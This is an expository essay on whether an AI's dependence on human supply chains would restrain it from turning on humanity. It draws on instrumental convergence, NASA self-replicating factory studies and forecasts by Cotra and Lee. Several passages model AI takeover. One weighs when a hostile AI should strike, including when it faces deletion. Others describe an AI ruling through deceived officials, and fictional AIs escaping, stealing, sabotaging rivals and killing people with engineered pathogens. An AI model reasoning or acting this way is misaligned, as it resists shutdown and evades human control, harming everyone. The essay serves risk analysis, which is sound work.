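# AI that does not need supply chains: resource limits, fast manufacturing and existential risk

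## How supply chains enter arguments about existential risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on chips, which need buildings to house them and power stations to supply them with electricity. People build and maintain all of these through supply chains, the sequences of mines, factories, carriers and workers that turn raw materials into working products. Some researchers fear that a future AI could act against humanity and wipe it out. Whether the AI could survive doing so depends partly on whether it would still need people to keep its hardware running. It would not need them if it could make what it required from the matter and energy around it.

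An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided these risks into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature future that is badly and irreparably flawed, and ruin after a good start. An existential catastrophe could therefore leave people alive but permanently without control of their future. Bostrom used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why the category deserves its own name. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years and only total extinction would deprive humanity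 of all that time. Most people, he thought, see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors.

Much of the worry about AI concerns agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an artificial agent, very roughly, as an AI system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model that only answers questions barely fits this description, but it fits better once developers wrap it in software that lets it act. A person states an objective in plain words, the model draws up a plan, and the software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents are rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, and incidents involving misuse and user safety are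 increasing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an agent misaligned when its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Small cases are easy to find in very simple systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that researchers rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, was moved to an environment full of keys, where it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Experts disagree widely about how likely similar misalignment in a far more capable system is to end in loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

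### Why almost any goal calls for resources

An AI can endanger people even if its goal does not mention them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008 at a workshop at the University of Memphis, using the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot cannot play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also needs computing power to run its algorithms, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, explains that extra money would help it buy chess books and tutors. The same reasoning could lead it to break into computers and rob banks. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the paper behind the talk, extends the argument to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One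 is a drive to acquire resources, and the talk listed the basic ones as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy available to do work.

Tarsney and Thorstad both start from the formulation in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a very intelligent system could care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Hardly anyone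 has an urge to file a tax return, but people with very different goals do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with those goals.

Bostrom thought it unwarranted to assume that an AI with a modest goal would stop at modest resources, because spare matter and energy can always go into backup systems, defences, or computers that work out a better plan. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use further resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility would keep checking as long as this sacrificed nothing that mattered to it and no other action had higher expected utility.

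People are mostly bystanders in these arguments. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that they might threaten the AI's plans and that they "certainly constitute physical resources". But an AI could also do enormous harm while ignoring them, because they depend on the same land, water, air and sunlight that a growing industry would use. In the best-known version, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI begins construction on a planetary scale and covers the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, rocket launchers, and computing centres with cooling towers. Humanity dies of habitat destruction, much as other species have when people built where they lived.

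In the book, the AI does the building work with "nanotech factories and assemblers", "perhaps within days or weeks". The scenario therefore assumes a way of making things that does not depend on existing industry. Bostrom's earlier paper noted that expansion may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack an easy way to acquire resources or to turn generic matter into useful infrastructure. How strongly the resource argument applies to a given AI thus depends on how that AI can manufacture.

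Thorstad criticizes the argument on other grounds. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will pursue power, and the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot has no such concerns because Omohundro gave it only one goal. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the leading mathematical ones establish the third claim, which the case for catastrophe depends on.

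Tarsney is more sympathetic. He models an agent's choices as a decision tree, treats its unknown final goals as a random draw from the possible ones, and concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent aim. But many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about what the agent wants, so the thesis may predict less than it seems to. It predicts more for agents with a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that needed nothing from human suppliers would be closer to that position than one that depended on them.

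### One chip, from quartz mine to power plant

AI systems in 2026 depend on ordinary industry to expand, and people do that industrial work or run the machines that do it. In a January 2026 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra listed what AI systems would have to do to keep multiplying without people on hardware like today's: mine quartz, make wafers, etch them into chips, construct giant buildings for the chips, and build new power sources.

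The silicon in a chip comes from silica, which is abundant in forms such as quartzite. Smelters turn the silica into silicon metal, and chemical plants purify some of that metal into polysilicon, the grade that chips and solar cells require. Schnebele (2026) estimates in *Silicon*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, that China accounted for almost 80 per cent of the world's production of silicon materials in 2025. Purification is the difficult step. At the end of 2024, one American facility announced that it would stop producing polysilicon because it had failed to reach the quality and volume its customer required.

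The other rock is high-purity quartz, which is used to make crucibles and does not end up in the chip. Crystal growers melt polysilicon in crucibles of fused quartz because a dirty crucible would spoil the melt. The raw material for these crucibles contains less than 100 parts per million of impurities. Several countries produce it, and the United States is estimated to be the leading producer. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, reports that two companies produce it around the town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Miners there dig out pegmatite, a coarse-grained rock, and plant workers crush, wash and sort it before further physical, chemical and heat treatment. High-purity quartz has no economic substitute for most uses. The workforce is small for such a widely needed material. When The Quartz Corp closed one of its Spruce Pine plants indefinitely, it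 cut 20 to 30 jobs.

The next step is to make the wafer. In the Czochralski method, which the American Ceramic Society describes as the primary industrial process, operators lower a seed crystal into the molten silicon and slowly draw out a large ingot. Workers at the wafer plant then slice the ingot into thin discs and polish them.

A chipmaker builds circuits on each disc layer by layer, using lithography machines that print each layer's pattern with light. The finest patterns require machines from the Dutch company ASML, which had more than 44,000 employees and bought from 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Its employees work at more than 60 locations, including its main campus near Veldhoven in the Netherlands and sites in Connecticut, Taiwan and South Korea. Many of the machines go to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms. Most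 of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, with others in China, Japan and the United States. The company has more than 90,000 employees, according to its annual report for 2025.

Before a finished AI processor goes into a server, staff at a packaging plant mount it close to stacks of memory chips, which come from other fabs, on a shared base that carries signals between them. TSMC sells one such service, called CoWoS, and reports that it has grown strongly since 2023 because of demand from AI. Other workers fit the packaged chips onto boards and the boards into servers, and drivers, sailors and air crews move the goods between these places.

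The server ends up in a data centre, where construction crews have installed the cooling and electrical equipment as well as putting up the building, and technicians replace whatever fails. Electricity comes from power plants with their own operators and maintenance staff, over lines that repair crews maintain. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, stresses that the grid has countless parts that can break, and that people are also essential to many stages of manufacturing the replacements.

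### The argument from dependence

AI Impacts drew a conclusion about existential risk from facts like these. It was replying to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. If that happened in a society like the present one, AI Impacts answered, the AI would probably doom itself too. Both sides in a conflict can lose. In general form the argument has four claims:

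1. AI hardware wears out, and an AI that is to keep running must have it replaced.
2. Replacement runs through a long chain in which people do the work.
3. Without those people, an AI could not rebuild the chain quickly.
4. So dependence on people holds back an AI that would otherwise destroy them, or grow against their will.

In support of the first claim, AI Impacts puts the lifespan of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, at about five to seven years. Power plants need fuel and repairs much sooner. The argument for the third claim is that much of the knowledge needed to make advanced chips is held by engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy.

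The fourth claim covers two situations. An AI that killed everyone would lose its suppliers. If it left people alive but wanted more hardware than they were willing to give it, they could refuse to make the chips, ship them or connect them to the grid. Cotra accepts the point about the first situation. She writes that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would fail too.

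The argument relies on the same motive as Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. AI Impacts supposes an AI with long-term goals, which must survive to pursue them and so has a reason to keep its suppliers alive. An AI without long-term goals might be indifferent to its own survival, but it would also have less reason to gather resources.

Supply-chain independence is an agent's ability to maintain, repair and multiply its own hardware from matter and energy within reach. If an agent had it, the first claim would still hold, because its hardware would wear out, but the second and third would not. The agent would replace the hardware itself, and it would have no supply chain to rebuild if human workers died or refused to work.

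## What it means for an agent to be independent of supply chains

No AI system is close to full supply-chain independence in 2026. But an agent could stop needing people long before it stopped needing factories, so it makes sense to speak of degrees. There are four, and an agent that reaches one of them has also reached those above it in the list:

1. Freedom from human expertise. The agent knows how to do every job in its supply chain, though people still do the physical work. An example would be an AI that could talk an untrained person through the repair of any machine in a chip factory.
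2. Freedom from human labour. Machines that the agent controls do the physical work as well. Robots might run the existing mines, chip factories and power stations, with crewless ships carrying goods between continents.
3. Freedom from distant suppliers. The agent can make everything it needs in one place, from the rock, water and sunlight there, though it may need a very large plant to do so. A factory on the Moon that built its own replacements out of lunar soil would qualify.
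4. Freedom from prepared materials and factories of any kind. The agent's hardware takes in untreated matter and turns it into more hardware, much as a bacterium grows and divides.

The lunar factory is slightly harder to classify. Like a bacterium, the factory as a whole takes in untreated matter and makes more of itself, but a computer inside it could not do that alone. The computer would need the smelter, the workshops and the solar panels, and an enemy who destroyed the smelter would eventually stop everything else. Freedom from factories should count as a separate degree of independence because a bacterium does not rely on facilities like these, and its descendants can scatter and live apart.

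### Automation, replication, autarky and control

People usually measure full automation by how much human workers still add to output, which is different from whether machines can do without human labour. In a later 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra set out three thresholds for any sector of the economy. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can just barely keep the sector producing without people. They reach "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow the sector more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Farming has not reached even adequacy. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied yields, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand still and output would fall to zero.

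So an industry can be heavily automated and still depend entirely on people. An AI could also be independent of human labour while producing only a small fraction of what people and machines produce together. It would need adequacy only in the industries that keep it running, such as chips, chipmaking equipment and power, so it could become independent before anyone automated nursing or teaching.

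Self-replication also differs from independence of supply chains, because a machine can copy itself and still rely on suppliers for almost everything. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the record of a NASA summer study, mentions a robot that "reproduces" only by inserting a fuse into another robot that someone else has otherwise finished. Nor does an independent agent need any single machine that copies itself. A lathe cannot make another lathe on its own, but an industry that contains lathes can produce more of them. The study likened a whole industrial nation to a growing, self-replicating organism made up of people and machines.

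Economists call a nation autarkic if it produces everything it consumes. An AI in such a nation would still depend on people, because the nation has only replaced foreign workers with its own. In *Dreams of Autarky*, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) argued that futurists habitually overestimate how much independence future technology will bring. A worldwide division of labour made people rich, and small isolated groups remain far less capable than small groups that trade. Hanson accepted that high levels of autarky are physically possible, but doubted that anyone would choose to pay for them.

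That argument is good for people who have willing trading partners, but it is weaker for an AI that expects its partners to turn against it, or intends to turn against them, because such an AI would seek independence for security rather than for cheap goods. Becoming independent would still take a lot of resources, and an AI that did it too early would be poorer and slower than rivals that kept trading.

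An agent can control its suppliers without being independent of them. An AI might own the mines and pay the miners, or deceive or threaten them. Those methods could stop the miners from refusing to work, but the AI would still lose its supply if the miners died. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

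### Cotra's and Buterin's definitions

In a January 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed replacing the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which she considers too vague to settle arguments about progress, with "self-sufficient AI". She defined it as a set of AI systems together with their physical infrastructure: the chips, the industries that produce and power the chips, and the robots that build and maintain those industries. To qualify, the AI systems must be able to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

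Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had earlier suggested something similar as a definition of AGI. According to Coinlive's report of his post on X, he would call an AI an AGI if it could keep civilisation going by itself after all humans disappeared and it was loaded into robot bodies. He added that this would be very difficult to measure.

Buterin's thought experiment gives the AI robots, so it tests only what the AI is able to do, while Cotra's test also depends on what people have already built. Suppose an AI could run every power plant through robots, but companies had left construction and maintenance to human crews. If everyone died, the AI might struggle to build enough robots before the grid failed. It would pass Buterin's test and probably fail Cotra's, although she allows that it might find a creative solution. She sees the dependence on deployment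 as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate chip production quickly once they can, and anyone who doubts that has an important disagreement with her about the future.

Both definitions require the second degree of independence, freedom from human labour. Dead humans can neither give advice nor do physical work, so an AI that had only learned everything the experts knew would fail both tests. But neither definition requires freedom from distant suppliers or from factories. Cotra lists tasks from mining quartz to building power sources, which robots would do in mines and factories like today's. Her AI population would still count as self-sufficient if crewless ships carried its wafers across an ocean, and Buterin's civilisation could also keep its ports.

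The word "indefinitely" adds a requirement, because a growing AI population would have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran short, and perhaps cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry. Cotra speculates that this process could eventually lead to microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours, but AI would not need to reach that stage to count as self-sufficient.

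An AI that met both definitions could therefore have a long and fragile supply chain. For example, a flood in Spruce Pine might cut off its quartz, even though no miner there could go on strike.

### Closure: from a sea of parts to lunar soil

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-copying system supplies. The study of self-copying machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to know what logical organisation a machine would need to reproduce.

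Von Neumann imagined a machine afloat in a "sea" of spare parts, with a manipulating arm and a memory tape. The machine picks up a part and checks whether it is the one that the instructions on the tape call for. If not, it throws the part back and tries another. When it has the right part, it looks for the next, joins the two, and continues until it has built a duplicate of itself. The original then copies its tape onto the duplicate's blank tape and switches the duplicate on.

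Von Neumann's machine follows the instructions on its tape to build the body, then copies the instructions without interpreting them. This answers the old objection that a machine building itself from a description would also need a description of the description, and so on for ever. He described this machine only informally, and used an abstract grid of squares for a rigorous proof. Each square was in one of 29 states and changed according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern on this grid could act as a universal constructor, able to build any machine that can be assembled from a given set of parts. If such a constructor is itself made of those parts and receives its own description, it builds a copy of itself.

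None of this shows that a machine can live off the land. The sea contains exactly the parts that the machine needs, already finished and free of charge. A team at NASA's summer study, held in Santa Clara, California, in 1980, tried to replace the sea with lunar soil. Freitas and Gilbreath give its list of what full closure would take:

- Matter: the system can extract every material it uses and make every part. To check the parts, an engineer would in effect take the whole factory to pieces, down to the last screw, and ask whether the factory could produce each piece.
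- Energy: it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build and run its copies. In one of the team's two designs, every factory had to make solar cells for its replicas on top of its normal products.
- Information: it can direct all this work itself. A lunar factory that operators on Earth steered by remote control could copy its machinery, but its instructions would still come from outside.

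Full closure means that nobody has to prepare or deliver the system's inputs. Sunlight and soil still enter it, because a sealed box that keeps copying itself would violate the laws of thermodynamics.

The team proposed to approach closure in four phases. A robot would first assemble a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, and the duplicate would have to assemble another, to prove that the ability had passed from parent to offspring. The robot would next use extra parts to build other useful things. In the third phase, the engineers would give it only ingots, bars and sheets of metal, so it would have to make the parts and the machines that make parts, but it would still depend on others to smelt the metal. In the last phase it would get only minerals, ores and soil. The team expected each of the last two phases to be much harder than the one before.

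People who mention "the NASA lunar factory" usually mean a design that starts with a seed of 100 tons. Robots leave the lander, level the ground, melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs and put up a canopy of solar cells. After a year of setup, the factory is a disc 120 metres across that draws about 1.7 megawatts. It then produces 100 tons of its own components in a year, which amounts to one copy of itself.

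The team called these figures crude estimates, and nobody built the factory or any part of it. The team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and took one year as a trial value for the replication time. It then estimated the mass of each subsystem, got a total of between 63 and 146 tons, and concluded that its starting figure was consistent. This is a useful check that the idea is not absurd.

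Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain why self-replicating machinery appealed to some people at NASA. A 1979 workshop considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. Ordinary machinery would have needed 6,000 years, while machinery that copied itself would have needed less than 20. NASA's incoming leaders decided not to fund the plan.

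The study gives a range of 90 to 96 per cent for the factory's closure, but that range comes from earlier work on space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. Planners called the remaining 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", because a factory, like a body, would need small amounts of things it could not make. These parts included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to manufacture.

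The team's own calculation concerned chemical elements. For each element it worked out how much soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it that the plant extracts, which the team set at 0.93. Lunar soil is about 6.8 per cent aluminium, so a product containing 10 per cent aluminium requires about 1.6 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so for a product containing just 1 per cent copper, R is nearly 750 kg. A plant that extracts all its elements from the same soil, one after another, must process enough for the element that requires the most soil.

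The team tried three recipes for a factory. The first used 84 elements, in the proportions that American industry consumed them, and needed 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of product to supply all of its own material. A simpler recipe with 28 elements needed 1,631 kg, and the team's own design, with 18 elements, needed 45 kg. In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil supplied more than 90 per cent of the mass. Supplying the last few per cent multiplied the digging by between ten and a thousand. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth. A factory that had to be fully independent would need a design based on a few common elements.

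Later plans for lunar industry also leave full closure to the end. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) starts with equipment that cannot fully copy itself and that operators on Earth control remotely, then moves towards full closure and autonomy. The paper estimates that this could take as little as 12 tons landed over about 20 years. In a staged lunar plan that Jack Clark summarised in a newsletter, the factory does not make all its own electronics until the sixth generation of machinery.

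### Why the last few per cent can decide the outcome

A hypothetical machine weighs 1,000 kg and copies itself. It makes 960 kg of each copy and imports the other 40 kg as chips, so its closure is 96 per cent by mass. If its owner has 4,000 kg of chips and cannot get more, the chips run out after 4,000 / 40 = 100 copies.

If every machine makes one copy per round, one machine becomes 64 after six rounds. By then the machines have used the chips for 63 copies, and the warehouse has enough left for 37 more. The seventh round therefore ends with 101 machines instead of 128, and growth stops. At the NASA design's rate of one copy a year, this would take seven years.

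A warehouse with ten times as many chips would help only a little, because the machines would still run out in the tenth round. Better closure has a similar effect. If each copy needed only 1 kg of imported chips (99.9 per cent closure), the original stock would last until the twelfth round. The machines would depend on the stock until they could make the chips as well.

Now suppose 400 kg of chips arrive every year. The owner can add ten machines a year, whether there are 100 machines ready to build them or 100,000. Imports now limit growth, and the machines' ability to copy themselves hardly matters. Chips also wear out. If they last six years, which is within the range that AI Impacts gives for GPUs, each machine needs almost 7 kg of replacements a year. An inflow of 400 kg can then keep only 60 machines running, so the owner of 101 machines would end up with fewer.

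Freitas and Merkle state that a population of self-copying machines can keep growing exponentially only if it has abundant material, energy and information, can get rid of its waste, has room to spread, and does not lose too many members to wear or attack. If any of these conditions fails, growth may become slower than exponential, such as a fixed number of new machines a year, or stop.

A percentage by mass is also a poor measure of how hard the gap is to close. Forty kilograms of chips fits in a small box, but to make them the owner would have to add a chip factory. That factory would need lithography machines, and ASML relies on thousands of suppliers to build its own. The NASA team ran into the general problem that every machine added to fill one gap may contain parts that create new gaps. The list of parts stops growing only if each kind of part requires, on average, fewer than one new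 kind. Starting from 1,000 kinds, an average of 0.5 leads to 2,000 in total, and an average of 0.9 leads to 10,000.

The world's industry, with people running it, already makes all the kinds of machine it uses, so the chain of machines needed to make other machines does end somewhere. But the team could not say how small a self-sufficient machine economy might be, and this is probably the most important number missing from the subject. If a few buildings would be enough, an AI could become independent in one place, possibly without anyone noticing. If it would take something like the present world economy, an AI would have to automate most of that economy first.

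For the space planners, 96 per cent was a good result because Earth could supply the rest, and one rocket carrying 4 per cent of a factory is far cheaper than 25 rockets carrying all of it. An AI that has killed its suppliers or lost their cooperation gets no deliveries, so at 96 per cent it can grow only until its stock of the remaining 4 per cent runs out.

### Testing the definition

An alga meets the physical requirement for independence from supply chains. It is a free-living replicator, meaning that it copies itself using untreated matter and energy from its surroundings. It grows and divides using light, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, without factories or prepared materials. But it is not an agent in the sense used here, because it has no plans and does not build computers. The alga shows that a physical system can exist without a supply chain, but not whether hardware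 capable of running an advanced AI could do the same.

A "self-copying" desktop 3D printer can print many of the plastic parts for another printer, but somebody has to buy the motors, circuit boards and plastic filament, plug the machine into the mains and assemble the parts. It has none of the four degrees of independence and would fail even the first of NASA's four phases, in which the robot receives every part but does the assembly itself.

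The proposed desktop nanofactory is harder to classify. It would use molecular manufacturing, a proposed method in which machines build objects by placing atoms or small molecules one by one. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the device would make diamond-like products and would itself be made of the same kinds of parts it could produce. It might therefore be able to make nearly all of its own parts. Most of its materials would come from only 12 elements, which would fit the NASA team's advice to keep the list of materials short.

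The nanofactory would still need a feedstock, a prepared material to work on, such as natural gas, propane, acetylene or another simple hydrocarbon. It might also need small amounts of other simple molecules containing oxygen, nitrogen or silicon. It would need electrical power and cooling too. Someone would have to drill for the gas or synthesise it, purify it and deliver it, and keep the power on. So the nanofactory could replace thousands of specialised suppliers with a handful, but an AI would still need distant suppliers unless the gas and power were available nearby. Even then, the AI would depend on prepared materials.

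Hanson noted that K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* popularised nanotechnology, moved from one of these conceptions to the other. Drexler first described tiny factories that could wander the landscape like bacteria and feed on whatever they found. He later preferred factories the size of a refrigerator, fed with a few standard chemicals. Hanson also pointed out that either kind would need fully automated manufacturing as well as control over individual atoms. That automation would have to include quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, so closure of instructions could remain a problem after engineers had solved the chemistry.

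Suppose a country has automated every mine, factory and power station within its borders and imports nothing. Its AI systems, taken together, do not need human labour. They might still depend on distant suppliers, since a large country can have long supply chains of its own. If one of those systems turned against the rest, the others would still be its suppliers. They run the plants that provide its chips and electricity, on behalf of the plants' owners, and they could cut it off. Anyone who claims that "AI" is independent therefore has to specify which systems count as one agent, and whether they would act as one.

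An AI that directs workers by earpiece is independent of human expertise but not of human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces, alongside millions of robots, might one day be enough to sustain an AI population. Lee agreed that such an arrangement could come well before full self-sufficiency, but thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. A robot may do 99 per cent of a job and still need a person on site for the rest, for example at a mine in Chile. Cotra guessed that the AI systems running at the time also needed tens of millions of people, though nobody had done the detailed count she wanted to see.

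## Does needing people restrain a hostile AI?

AI Impacts argues that as long as people run the power grid and make the chips, an AI that killed them all would also destroy itself. An AI that wanted lasting power would have to wait until it could run its own supply chain.

A very capable AI might work out how to do all the necessary jobs itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but replies that the AI could not be confident in its ability without trying. Until it had run a chip factory and repaired a power grid, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with good hands would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still find it hard to learn a trade.

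The AI could first practise supporting itself without people, but AI Impacts thinks people would be much more likely to notice. Finding out whether a superintelligent AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid is much easier than finding out whether it is lying about its goals, which may be very hard. People might even ask an AI to prove that it could recreate itself, for example by designing a self-copying space probe, and AI Impacts considers that request obviously dangerous.

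This second reply is weaker than the first. Practice exposes a hostile AI only if the AI has no innocent reason to be in the factory. If a chipmaker pays for an AI to run its production line, the practice looks like ordinary work.

One commenter on the essay objected more broadly that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many. The commenter argued that the essay does little to answer this because it never considers how an AI that wanted to solve these problems would go about it. That criticism seems fair. AI Impacts shows that one plan is bad, but whether an AI would follow it anyway depends on its alternatives.

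Let p be the chance that the AI survives and rebuilds if it kills everyone now, and q the chance that it ends up in secure control if it waits. An AI that cares only about long-term control should strike now only if p is greater than q. AI Impacts gives good reasons to think that p is small in a world like today's, but says little about q. If p is 1 per cent and q is 50 per cent, the AI should wait. If its developers are about to delete it and q has fallen to 0.5 per cent while p is still 1 per cent, it should strike, although it will probably die.

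### Keeping people at work

An AI could also take control and leave people alive to run its supply chain, using pay, persuasion or threats. AI Impacts responds that the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate. They live all over the world and probably disagree about politics, so winning them over should be much harder than persuading a small group the AI has chosen.

But most of these people would not have to agree to a takeover. A technician in a Taiwanese chip factory would only have to keep coming to work, which they already have a reason to do. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* points out that people are already building server farms, adding chip-making capacity and expanding power supplies of their own accord. An AI would have to persuade, deceive or threaten the much smaller group of people who could stop it, such as senior officials, company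 heads and military officers.

*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that workers can in effect veto a political order by withdrawing their contribution to it, and that they lose this veto when AI takes over their jobs. Even before then, they can use it only if they know there is something to veto and enough of them act together. If an AI ruled through human officials, workers might never find out. If it ruled openly, a strike at the power stations could shut down much of its hardware, but it would also cut power to the strikers' own homes, hospitals and water pumps.

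The strength of this veto depends on how many people the AI needs. Cotra guessed tens of millions for present systems. Lee expects the number to stay high even after robots take over most of the work, because the remaining jobs are scattered. His examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. An AI could not gather the workers it needs in one place.

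Lee also gave a reason to doubt that the number could settle at about a thousand. An AI that needed only a thousand bodies could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. In his view, people remain necessary because there are too many jobs for fragile, expensive robots to fill. He did not claim to know the number, and said it might be millions, or tens or hundreds of millions.

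Cotra and Lee did not settle how many people an AI would need, but Cotra explained why the number matters. If an AI needs only thousands or hundreds, a few people it coerces, or who willingly defect to it, could be enough to sustain it. An AI that needs 20 million workers must keep whole countries going, because those workers need food, medicine and roads, and will have families and governments. But an AI that needs only 2,000 could keep them in one guarded town, and a strike by the rest of humanity would make no difference to it.

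Even at present, an AI's need for people would protect fewer of them than it seems to. Suppose an AI needs 50 million workers, and each of them needs ten other people to feed, treat and teach them and their children. That makes 550 million people, less than 7 per cent of the world's roughly 8.2 billion. The AI would have no industrial reason to keep the other 93 per cent alive. Killing that many people without wrecking the industries the AI needed would be very hard, so this is a limiting case rather than a plan anyone should expect to work. Still, an AI's dependence on people in general doesn't make any particular person safe. If the survivors never regained control of their future, the outcome would also be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

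This way of ruling could last a long time. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully autonomous factories, because it requires advances in AI thinking but not in robots. Lee thinks the gap could in theory be a decade or more, though he hopes people would not put up with taking orders from an AI.

### Letting people build the replacement

People might also build the AI's independent supply chain for it, before any conflict begins. This happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025. By December 2027, a misaligned AI called Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup in the United States. But people could probably still shut it down if they tried, so Agent-5 works through ordinary politics instead.

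In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones in which AI plans production. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the very high pay. Agent-5 guides them through every detail of building factories, using smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

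The AI still does not turn on people, because trade with the human economy helps its robot economy grow faster. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a sham peace and hand over to a joint successor, which waits unusually long to turn on people because its chances keep improving. By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI then expands around human settlements for about three months, decides that people are too much of an obstacle, and kills them with biological weapons in mid-2030.

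The order of events matters more here than the dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the scenario shows roughly the most likely timing, and that their team's median dates for artificial general intelligence ranged from 2028 to 2035. In the story, people probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the great robot build-up starts. They live for another two and a half years, during which the AI first needs their work and then has no urgent reason to attack. The AI's need for their work delays their deaths but does not restore their control.

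Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reaches the same end more violently. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, earns and steals money, and sabotages competing AI companies. It cannot reach some military laboratories whose computers have no outside connection, and it worries that a rival AI will emerge there. It wants to weaken human control soon, but it still depends on human infrastructure.

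Sable therefore designs a virus that will let it choose whom to save. The infection feels like a mild cold but causes twelve types of cancer about a month later. Existing drugs treat only eight of them and are in short supply. A small version of Sable can propose a cure for each patient after analysing their genome for an hour, so people devote every GPU in the world to running it. A tenth of humanity is dead within six months, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. Later, android factories build replacements as more people die.

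Sable does not kill everyone at once, and its whole attack is designed to get around the problem that AI Impacts described. Molecular machines appear only near the end of the story, three years after Sable leaves the laboratory. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they deliberately wrote a takeover by an AI with no general ability to manufacture things with atomic precision. They think a superintelligence probably would have an overwhelming technological advantage, but that it would not need one to win.

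*Resources for Part II* also says that the story is not a prediction. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the story deliberately takes an especially slow and comprehensible route among the plausible ones. One step still needs a lot of luck or very good planning, because a plague that kills a tenth of the population could easily close the chip factories as well, particularly if it kills the engineers who know how to run them. Sable can decide who receives a cure, which helps, but the story also needs capable humanoid robots to be ready within a year or two of the outbreak. Lee, who expects useful robots to spread much more slowly, would presumably reject that step.

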